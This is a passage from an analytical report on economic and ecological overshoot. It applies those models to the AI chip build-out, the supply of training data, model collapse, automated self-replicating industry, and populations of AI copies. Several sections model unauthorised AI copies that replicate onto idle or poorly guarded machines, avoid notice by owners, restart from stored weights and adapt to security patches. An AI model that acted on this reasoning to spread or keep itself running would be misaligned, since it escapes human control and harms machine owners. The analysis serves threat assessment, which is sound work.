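The telecoms bust after 2000 shows how badly a build-out can overshoot. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, but for most of the boom it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow about 160-fold at the rate they believed and fourfold at the actual rate.

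When the companies couldn't sell enough capacity to pay their debts, investment collapsed, and with it construction, share prices and the sales of equipment makers. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network companies, went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fibre lay unused. But internet traffic kept growing throughout, and the network survived and later carried far more traffic at low prices.

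AI differs from this case in at least two ways. Most new fibre was idle from the start, while AI companies are short of computing power. But an unused chip may be outdated in five years, while unused fibre can still be useful after twenty, so owners of surplus chips would have much less time to wait for demand to catch up.

### Will demand keep pace?

There is a good case that demand will keep up with the build-out, at least for the next year or two. The IEA reports that major AI developers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year. Demand can also grow without new users, because people are giving AI longer tasks. Video generation, extended reasoning and work by agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

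The cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026, which supports this view because a glut would have pushed it down. The IEA also expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, which would make overbuilding difficult before then.

Revenue is a better test than use, because companies need revenue to repay their debts. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that some of the largest technology companies would need about $600 billion of revenue a year to break even on their AI data centres, and were about $500 billion short. Spending has risen sharply since then, but revenue has risen faster. If revenue started at a tenth of spending and continued to grow fivefold a year while spending grew by 75 percent a year, revenue would catch up in a little over two years.

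But fivefold growth is unlikely to last that long. It started from a small base, and some of the revenue probably comes from start-ups spending their investors' money. Falling prices also make revenue harder to increase. If a task becomes ten times cheaper, customers have to buy more than ten times as many tasks for revenue to grow.

The risk of a glut is probably greater towards 2030 than now. The IEA notes that investment in chip factories and energy equipment could allow data centres to grow faster after 2030. If demand has slowed by the time those factories are ready, the same investment will produce a surplus.

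### What a bust would leave behind

A data centre may still be worth running when its owner can't repay the loan that paid for it. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build one and repays the loan over five years at 8 percent interest, or $2.5 billion a year. Running the centre costs another $0.5 billion a year, and customers pay $3.5 billion. If a glut halves that income to $1.75 billion, the company can't make its loan payments, but a lender who took over the centre would still earn $1.25 billion a year by running it. Shutting down would make sense only if income fell by more than about 86 percent, to below the running cost.

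A bust would therefore probably change who owned the machines and what the owners charged before it reduced how many were running. Computing power would fall steeply and stay low only if demand remained so weak that hardly anyone replaced old chips. If chips lasted five years on average and none were replaced, half would be gone after about three and a half years. The buildings and grid connections would last much longer, which would make it cheaper to expand again.

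Cheap machines could help AI copies that pay their own rent. In the earlier example, each copy earned $50 a day and paid $36 in rent, and the population doubled every 12.5 days. At half the rent, it would double every 2.7 days. But if weak demand for AI caused the bust, copies would probably earn less too. If rent and earnings both halved, the population would again double every 12.5 days.

Unauthorised copies could also run on idle machines. The earlier upper estimate of 560,000 available chips was based on 20 percent of chips being idle enough for their owners not to notice an intruder. If a bust raised that share to 50 percent, the estimate would rise to 1.4 million, enough for a growing population of copies to double 1.3 more times. The increase would be smaller if owners switched off idle machines to save electricity.

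How well idle chips were guarded would depend largely on who owned them. The five largest cloud companies own most AI computing power, and Epoch AI finds that their share has grown from 63 percent in early 2024. They could afford to keep guarding machines they weren't using. A smaller company in bankruptcy might lay off its security staff while its servers were still online.

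## Can AI run out of training data, and would that cause a collapse?

AI developers need text as well as chips, power and money, and people write a limited amount of it. A shortage of text can slow the improvement of models, but it doesn't limit how many copies run, because copying a finished model takes no new text. When Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to India in Palisade's test, every copy ran on the same weights without further training.

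Text also differs from ore because training on it doesn't use it up. A developer who has trained one model on all of Wikipedia can train the next one on it too, and so can every competitor. Developers can still run out of text that a model hasn't yet learned from. If that happened tomorrow, existing models would work as well as they do today, and a population of copies would keep growing at whatever pace its success and loss rates allowed.

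### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Its 2024 revision moved the date to about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The revision starts from Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token is about four bytes, or 0.8 English words. The revision estimates the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It treats 10 to 40 percent of this as good enough for training, and counts repeated use as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

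Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years. A stock of 100 trillion would last 2.2 years and a stock of 1,000 trillion 4.8 years, so a tenfold larger stock would delay the date it runs out by less than three years. Exponential growth in use likewise limits how much longer a larger stock of ore lasts in the World3 model.

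The first prediction was too early mainly because researchers learned to use poorer material. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it again. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that human data had run out in 2024. In Villalobos and colleagues' projections, that happens by 2025 only if developers train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on about 100 times as much text per weight as is efficient for training.

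### What developers use instead

The amount of human writing is now growing much more slowly than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites annual growth of 3 percent for web text and fourfold for the computing power used in training. At these rates, web text doubles about every 23 years and training computing power doubles every six months.

One response to a shortage of new text is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fall quickly. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes made models worse, because the models began to memorise the text. The team fixed this with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these changes matched the usual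 method with about a fifth of the data. If the saving held for the largest models, it would be equal to almost two years of growth in datasets.

Nobody knows whether it would hold at larger scales. Kim and colleagues mostly used 200 million tokens in their experiments. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) goes up to 3 billion tokens and 1.5 billion weights, but Llama 3 was trained on 5,000 times as much text, and Kimi K3 has almost 2,000 times as many weights. The paper also warns that getting the best results can take too many sequential training steps to be practical.

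AI-written text is much easier to get than human-written text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes such synthetic data as an increasingly important part of post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a large body of text.

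Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The checker supplies information that the model didn't have, so progress depends more on computing power and a supply of problems than on human writing. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems.

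In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether this success would extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. That doubt matters less for self-replication because it is easy to check whether a program runs or a new copy responds. The Claude models' rapid improvement in Palisade's tests suggests that a shortage of human text wasn't limiting their ability to self-replicate.

If all these substitutes failed, ability would probably plateau. Developers could still train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before levelling off. The company build-out would be at greater risk than the copies, since investors are paying partly for better models. A long stall could reduce demand and contribute to an investment bust.

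### How model collapse works

The opposite worry is that AI-written text will make later models worse. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year.

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in a model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with a fall in the number of running copies. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe the process. A first model learns from human text and generates new text, a second model learns from that, and so on. Three kinds of error build up:

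- A finite sample can miss rare words and facts.
- A model may be unable to represent some patterns exactly.
- The training procedure may not find the best possible version of the model.

Rare things disappear first. Later generations produce text with less variety and little resemblance to the original.

A word that makes up one millionth of a language has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million words. A model that only counts words would then never produce it, and neither would later models trained only on its output. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula which implies that a word with ten occurrences in a large original sample has about an 18 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. With 100 occurrences, the chance is 86 percent.

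The simplest case with numbers uses a bell curve, which has a mean and a variance, a measure of its spread:

1. Draw 100 samples from the true curve.
2. Calculate their mean and their average squared distance from it, and use these as the mean and variance of a new curve.
3. Discard the old samples, draw 100 from the new curve, and repeat.

The calculated variance is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the variance falls by an average of 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the original.

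A typical run loses even more, keeping only about 13 percent of its original variance, because a few unusually wide curves pull up the average. Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that it eventually shrinks to zero. The mean also drifts, so the curve narrows to a spike away from the original mean.

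With a million samples per generation, the same expected loss would take a million generations. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the world's text and concludes that developers could train trillions of models before noticing any total collapse. But that calculation includes only sampling error, and real models also make the other two kinds.

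Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on its own output. The fifth generation responded to a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance got worse, but only slightly when each generation also received a random tenth of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the study, the error levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

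### Does new data replace the old?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most studies of model collapse throw away the old data after each generation. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models' error grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

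They also proved the difference for a simple model that fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If the first generation's error is 1, the error after n generations is:

- With replacement: n
- With accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6

| Generation | Error if new data replace the old | Error if new data join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
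| No end | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

The tenth generation's output makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors have a tenth of their usual effect on the model and a hundredth of their usual effect on the squared error.

Accumulating data also keeps the bell curve from collapsing. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a bound that implies that, starting with 100 real samples, the expected variance never falls by more than 2 percent, however many generated samples are added. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a model that generates faces, its error still rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

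Real training looks much more like accumulation. As Schaeffer and colleagues argue, nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and the leading companies already hold large collections of human text. Turgeman and Tirer's version is more realistic because each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples that the model can't distinguish. In their setup, any constant share of real samples, however small, eventually brings the estimate to the true curve.

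Improvement may be very slow, however. If less than half of each new batch is AI-generated, the estimate of the mean improves at about the usual rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as many rounds. If 90 percent is AI-generated, their equations imply that halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. The AI-generated share of the web, 24 percent, is well below half, although the share among newly written pages is presumably higher. Developers can also choose sources with less AI text. Visokay and colleagues find it on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central websites, compared with 27.5 percent from the least connected.

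Some researchers are more pessimistic. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) cites work in which making about 1 percent of the training data synthetic changes how models improve with scale. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent can stop models from improving. These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer and colleagues, who found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, also expect models to lose some rare knowledge. Languages with little written text are at particular risk, because AI output can easily exceed what people have written in them.

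### When could data matter to a spreading population?

Copies of an AI system could suffer model collapse if they retrained only on their own output, but not if they never retrain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data.

Suppose independent copies succeed in 33 percent of their attempts to replicate, each success adds one copy, and 20 percent of copies disappear in the time an attempt takes. If each retraining cut the success rate by a twentieth of its current value, the population would start to shrink after ten retrainings. But any copies that kept the original weights would keep multiplying and soon outnumber the rest. Copies could also learn from which attempts had worked, and that information comes from outside the model.

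There is little evidence on whether running out of training data would cause a collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that when models revise their own text, the improvement usually stops within a few rounds. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the long-term effects of models deliberately training on one another's data. Fully retraining a model takes much more memory than running it, so many host machines couldn't do it.

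Outdated knowledge seems a more likely problem. The model stays the same while software and defences change, unlike in model collapse, which can happen even if the world never changes. Suppose each copy makes one attempt a day, 30 percent of attempts succeed, and 10 percent of copies disappear daily. The earlier formula for independent copies gives a stable population of two thirds of the available machines. If software updates halved the success rate every six months, the population would fall to about a third of the machines after six months. After nine and a half months, it could no longer replace its losses.

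This would be a real collapse caused by old training data, but copies could avoid it without any training by reading new security notices, as the Toronto worm did, or by switching to a newer open-weight model. Switching would let them benefit from data others had collected, for as long as developers kept publishing capable models.

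## Would AI that builds its own factories follow World3's path?

AI-run industry would use ores and energy to build more of itself, much as industrial capital does in World3. If anyone built it, it would probably grow many times faster than World3's economy. Whether it then collapsed would depend on which limit it reached first.

World3's equations give a first estimate of how fast such an industry could grow. In the standard run, industry reinvests about 37 percent of its output and doubles every 15 years while resources are plentiful. If it had no workers to support and reinvested everything, it would double every 2.8 years and keep growing until only about 16 percent of the resource remained, instead of a third. If resource use grew as fast as industry, the resource would fall from 60 to 30 percent of its original amount in about two and a half years, compared with 13 years in the earlier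 calculation.

### From von Neumann's automata to a lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to copy itself. His design had a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a device that duplicates the instructions, and a controller that passes the duplicate to the new machine. The machine both follows its instructions and copies them, as a living cell does with its DNA.

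A 1980 NASA summer study applied the idea to industry. It sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, run on sunlight and build a second factory from lunar soil in about a year. The team thought such a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass, while parts such as computer chips would come from Earth. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and even if only 4 percent of each new factory came from Earth, the next doubling would take about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts in a year.

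### How fast could automated industry double?

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) summarises a series of technical posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job in industry, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

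US government tables list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. Binder uses these tables, and a method that von Neumann also devised, to calculate which mix of industries would reproduce itself fastest. That mix has far more machinery and metal production, and far less consumer goods production, than today's economy.

Today, extra machines are little use without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would cheaply remove the need for extra workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

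The later posts relax some assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the actual US economy, which makes too few machine tools to expand at full speed immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes industry can use the best methods of any period since 1947 and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* examines how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself using solar panels as thin as plastic film.

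| Calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Part 1, with all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Part 1, with people consuming part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Part 2, energy output from today's starting point | About 4 years, then about 2 |
| Part 3, with re-chosen methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Part 4, energy supply only | About 10 days to a month |

In their 2025 work on an "industrial explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought also estimated about a year for robot factories using current technology. They expected an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and possibly a later one in which molecular-scale machines multiply much faster.

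*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, in which investment buys chips, chips and better software let AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more chips. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20 percent a year, enough to double output every 3.8 years, when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. With three added obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who can't switch tasks, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

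These numbers are poor forecasts, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. The model's default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 60 times the capital spending of the largest technology companies that year.

Binder's figures have a different weakness, because they give the fastest growth physically possible. According to a forum post sharing Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

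### The slowest indispensable input

The amount of its own output that an industry needs to build new capacity limits how fast it can grow. Part 4 calculates that in an all-electric economy using today's solar panels, the power sector needs 1.6 years of its own output to double its capacity. That limits growth to about 64 percent a year, however quickly everything else expands. Machine-tool makers need only a month of their output to double theirs, so speeding up their production would add almost nothing to growth.

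When one bottleneck is removed, another limits growth. With today's mix of fuels, for example, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 115 to about 150 percent a year, because steel and machine tools would then hold growth back.

Construction time is a separate limit. Part 3 includes a simple model in which equipment produces new equipment at rate a, but each addition takes a time d to come into use:

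- r = a × e^(−rd)

The table solves this for two values of a.

| Construction delay | Doubling time if a is 0.8 a year | Doubling time if a is 8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |
| 5 years | 35 months | 15 months |

With a two-year delay, making equipment ten times as productive speeds up growth by less than a factor of three. The delay also makes overshoot more likely. In the 22-month case, the industry always has more capacity under construction than in operation, so finishing every project would more than double its size. It could cancel some projects, but it would lose the materials and effort already spent on them.

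*GATE* puts the time to build a chip plant at 1.6 to 2.2 years. In the comments on Part 1, a reader argued that chip plants could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment, and that industry could compensate for slow construction by starting more plants at once. This is reasonable for buildings, but it would be harder to do with the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, which only ASML makes. Binder accepts that the tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

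Robot production also has bottlenecks. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the supply of precision gears would cap production at roughly 500,000 a year. That leaves room for only five doublings, although they expect gear makers to expand. New robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. These estimates assume human managers and workers, and leave out robots that build robots.

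Permits could affect the growth rate more than any machine. Part 3 assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory waiting. If permits and construction together took five years, the doubling time would be nearly three years (first column of the table).

### When growth speeds itself up

Binder's economy grows exponentially because its technology stays fixed. Growth theory has an alternative in which a larger economy supports more inventors, whose ideas raise productivity, so that the growth rate itself rises with output Y:

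- dY/dt = r₀Y(Y/Y₀)^b
- Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − br₀t)^(1/b)

Here r₀ is the growth rate at the starting output Y₀, and b sets how strongly growth accelerates. If b is above zero, output becomes infinite at time 1/(br₀). With growth starting at 3 percent a year and b equal to 0.5, that takes 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years.

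Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that both world population and economic growth fitted curves that become infinite at about the same date, 2052, give or take ten years. They read the date as a sign of a transition to a new kind of behaviour, which might already have begun, and did not expect anything to become infinite.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar model to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years and added random shocks. Output in the model still explodes, with a median date of 2047.

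Recent history fits this pattern badly, because more output no longer produces many more inventors. World population growth has fallen from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to less than 1 percent, because people had fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore the link between output and inventors, since an economy can turn output into chips and run more AI researchers on them. *Eureka all day long* reports a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which found that automating production alone leads to a constant growth rate. Explosive growth also requires AI to automate invention.

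Acceleration would make overshoot harder to avoid, because more doublings would happen within a fixed delay. In the example above, a two-year delay is 10% of the first doubling time but 2.3 times the tenth doubling time. In the delayed logistic model, a delay of 2.3 doubling times is just long enough to cause lasting cycles.

Roodman also tried a version in which production depletes natural resources. Output accelerates at first, but the loss of resources eventually outweighs the gains from new ideas, and the economy collapses. This resembles World3's standard run but happens faster. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about how strongly production depletes resources and how well technology can replace them.

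### Ores and recycling

Copper is the metal most likely to become a problem. Average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. An appendix to Part 1, written with heavy help from AI, estimates that an economy ten times today's size would mine ore with 0.15 percent copper, using about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

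World3's mechanism operates only when extraction takes up a large share of all capital, and metal extraction takes up far less than that. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy. The increases in metal costs described as realistic in Part 1 would reduce the maximum growth rate from 79 percent a year to about 77 percent. Aluminium, which makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, can also replace copper in most wiring.

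But these estimates stop at ten times today's economy, which is only 3.3 doublings away. Part 1 calls iron geologically unconstrained at any plausible scale, with more than 800 billion tonnes of ore available and 2.5 billion mined each year. 800 billion tonnes would last 320 years at that rate, but less than eight if mining doubled every year.

Recycling is little help to an industry growing this fast. Suppose machines last ten years and their production doubles every year. The machines retiring today were built when production was about a thousandth of its present level, so they can supply only about a thousandth of the metal for new ones. Once growth stopped, recycling could supply nearly all the metal needed. Metals therefore differ from World3's resource, which can be used only once. A shortage of ore could stop growth and still leave enough metal in circulation to maintain the existing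 machines.

Fuel can't be recycled, so the danger is closer to the one in World3. Part 1 estimates that doubling the economy with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain, and that a fivefold expansion would be impossible without substitutes. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

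Anyone in a race would still be tempted to use fossil fuels. In Part 4, the maximum growth rate is 115 percent a year with today's energy mix and 48 percent with solar power. Over three years, industry would grow 31-fold at the first rate and fourfold at the second. An industry that then had to replace its whole energy supply within two years would need to spend roughly 80 percent of its power on building solar capacity, because that capacity takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it.

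### Land and sunlight

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, or 8,650 times that rate. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all of that sunlight. This would take about 300 years at 3 percent annual growth, or about 13 years if energy use doubled every year.

The usable supply is smaller because about 30 percent of sunlight reflects back into space and panels capture only part of the rest. The table's land figures are based on the thin-film panels from Part 4. Its estimate for all solar power on Earth comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*

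| Energy supply | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on 1% of land | 3 | 1.6 |
| Panels on all land | 300 | 8.2 |
| Forethought's limit for Earth-based solar | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,650 | 13.1 |

An industry that covers 1 percent of the land would cover all of it in fewer than seven doublings, and the last doubling would take half the land. It would run into farms and forests well before then. Collecting solar power in space could in principle raise the limit on energy about a billionfold, but the industry would first have to move much of its equipment off the planet.

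### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels add relatively little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Fuels, nuclear power and energy beamed from space add heat that would not otherwise have been there.

One watt of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface eventually warms the planet by about 0.8°C. Present energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, or 0.03°C. Six doublings of non-solar energy use would raise this warming to 2°C, and seven to 4°C, in addition to any greenhouse warming. Growth would therefore reach the heat limit in about half as many doublings as the sunlight limit.

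Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory study, calculated in 2000 how heat would limit self-replicating machines. He considered microscopic machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves and use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they convert. Converting all life on Earth while warming the planet by only about 4°C would take them around 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter and so be easier to detect early.

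His reasoning also applies to factories. Processing a given mass takes a fixed amount of energy, so doing it faster releases more heat at once. The Earth has roughly a trillion tonnes of living matter, measured dry. Converting it in 20 months would take about 1,900 terawatts, nearly 100 times present energy use. At that power, factories with the same energy needs could process about 600 billion tonnes of material a year, about 300 times the world's steel production. The heat limit would therefore allow an enormous industry, but not many years of annual doubling.

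*GATE* includes a heat limit on computing, based on 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth:

- Usable computing = Q ÷ (1 + Q/L)

Q is the computing power installed and L is the limit. As Q grows, usable computing approaches L and never falls. The equation can produce only a plateau because it leaves out delay and lasting damage, both of which occur in the real climate. Oceans take decades to warm fully, so an industry that doubled every year could go through many doublings before the full effect appeared. But governments could measure energy use and calculate the warming in advance.

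### Which limits could cause a collapse?

| Limit | Stock or flow | Effect of overuse |
|---|---|---|
| Metal ores | Stock, but the metal can be reused | Extraction costs rise |
| Fossil fuels | Stock, gone once burned | Energy gets scarce and the climate warms |
| Land | Fixed area | Less room for farms and forests |
| Sunlight | Flow | None |
| Release of heat into space | Flow | Warming, with lasting damage to ice and ecosystems |

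An industry that ran on sunlight and recycled its metals could level off if it stopped adding machines in time. One that relied on fossil fuels would be closer to World3's standard run, and one that overheated the planet would be closer to the runs in which pollution ends growth. But warming might hurt people much more than machines. In World3, industry and population decline together partly because each depends on the other, but fully automated industry wouldn't need farms or a healthy workforce.

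### How far can substitution go?

Solow and Kaysen objected that World3 left out prices, and most economists would likewise expect prices to prevent a collapse caused by scarce materials, partly by encouraging substitutes. The economist Jesper Stage notes that the commodity booms of the early 1970s and of 2006 to 2014 both prompted predictions that the world was running out of key resources, but both ended without that happening. Crawford concludes in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* that people should fear stagnation more than depletion, since new technology is what overcomes scarcity.

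The record is strong evidence that one material can replace another, but weaker evidence about energy, which every process needs. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows (Part 4), so even perfect plants would allow only about one more doubling of output from the same energy.

Past substitution also took place in an economy that doubled every few decades. Suppose replacing copper with aluminium throughout industry took five years. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would expand by about 16 percent in that time, while one that doubled every year would grow 32-fold. AI engineers might redesign products much faster than people do, but new mines and smelters would still take time to build.

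Prices also don't rise in response to damage that nobody has to pay for. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, but a factory owner pays nothing for warming the planet unless governments impose a charge. If non-solar energy use doubled every year, governments would have about six years to agree on a charge before energy use was high enough to cause 2°C of warming.

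## Where does the comparison with animals and civilisations fail?

Ecologists and economists built overshoot models for animals, people and factories. AI copies differ from all three in at least five ways, most of which make a lasting collapse less likely. One difference is that copies could foresee a limit and hold back, but AI systems have so far done this poorly in experiments.

### Copies start fully able

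A new copy of an AI system can start making others as soon as it runs, whereas a young animal eats for months or years before it can reproduce, and a person for about two decades. Population models represent this wait with age groups, as World3 does, or with a delay.

A population grows much more slowly when its members take longer to mature. Suppose every adult adds one member a year and none die. If newcomers start reproducing after one year, the population doubles every year. If they start after three years, it doubles every 1.8 years.

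The time that animals and people take to grow up also causes some overshoot by itself. In World3's standard run, for example, a young population keeps growing after food runs short. AI copies don't have to grow up, so their number stops growing as soon as additions no longer exceed losses. This makes overshoot less likely when a limit takes effect immediately, as when a machine has no room for more copies. Overshoot becomes more likely when somebody has to notice a problem and respond, because a population that doesn't have to grow up doubles more times before they do.

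Growth might even speed up. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that millions of AI workers running in parallel could share what each learns, and so gain knowledge much faster than people. If copies did this, their success rate would rise as the population grew. The logistic equation assumes the opposite, that the growth rate per member is highest when the population is small.

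### A stopped copy can start again

In most population models, a population that reaches zero stays there. But when a copy of an AI system stops running, its weights can remain on a disk, where they need no power and don't age. A fall in the number of running copies may therefore be reversible.

Many plants and microbes have a similar reserve of dormant seeds or spores, called a seed bank. According to the review *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy*, dormancy spreads reproduction over a longer period and makes individuals less likely to die in bad conditions. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a desert plant whose seeds can survive for up to nine years. In the model, the plant would have a 62 percent chance of dying out within 50 years if its seeds survived for at most seven years, and a 77 percent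 chance if they survived for at most five.

Stored weights can outlast any seed, and people can copy them easily. Suppose 1,000 people hold the files needed to restart a population, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one restart that year is 99.996 percent. If 900 of them deleted their files, it would still be 63 percent.

A restart may fail, though. Unlike a seed, which can sprout on its own when rain comes, a file needs a person or a program to run it. The restarted population begins with very few copies, so a type that depends on cooperation could start below its critical size and die out again. It also faces whatever ended the previous population. If owners have patched the weaknesses the copies used, the stored model has to find new ones.

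*A Game of Life with dormancy*, a study of a simulated population on a grid, found that extinction became less likely when dormant individuals survived better. Most of the benefit came from individuals that were dormant only briefly. Long dormancy delays growth, and an AI model that has been dormant for a long time also faces newer defences when it restarts. Stored weights therefore make permanent collapse less likely and repeated outbreaks more likely.

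### A copy can run on less

Animals and people die without a minimum amount of food, but a copy of an AI system takes twice as long to do the same work when it gets half the computing time, and a paused copy needs only storage.

This breaks the assumption that each member uses a fixed amount of the resource. Suppose a set of machines can run C copies at full speed, and that a larger number, N, share the computing time equally. A copy at full speed adds others at rate a, and the loss rate is m. Sharing cuts each copy's additions to a × C/N, so the whole population adds aC per unit of time, however many copies there are:

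- dN/dt = aC − mN

The population settles at aC/m without overshooting. If the machines can run 1,000 copies at full speed (C), each full-speed copy adds 0.3 copies a day (a), and 10 percent of all copies disappear daily (m), the population levels off at 3,000 copies running at a third of full speed. If half the machines then vanished and all the copies could move to the rest, the population would fall towards 1,500 without a sudden die-off, with the remaining gap halving every seven days.

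Memory limits how much AI systems can save by running more slowly. A slow copy on its own machine uses as much memory as a fast one, and the machine costs as much to rent. Several agents can share one loaded model, but each still needs some memory of its own.

Copies could also switch to a smaller model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute. The paper's figures for working hours imply roughly 33 to 167 million of the more capable agents, so switching would let the same chips run 11 to 57 times as many.

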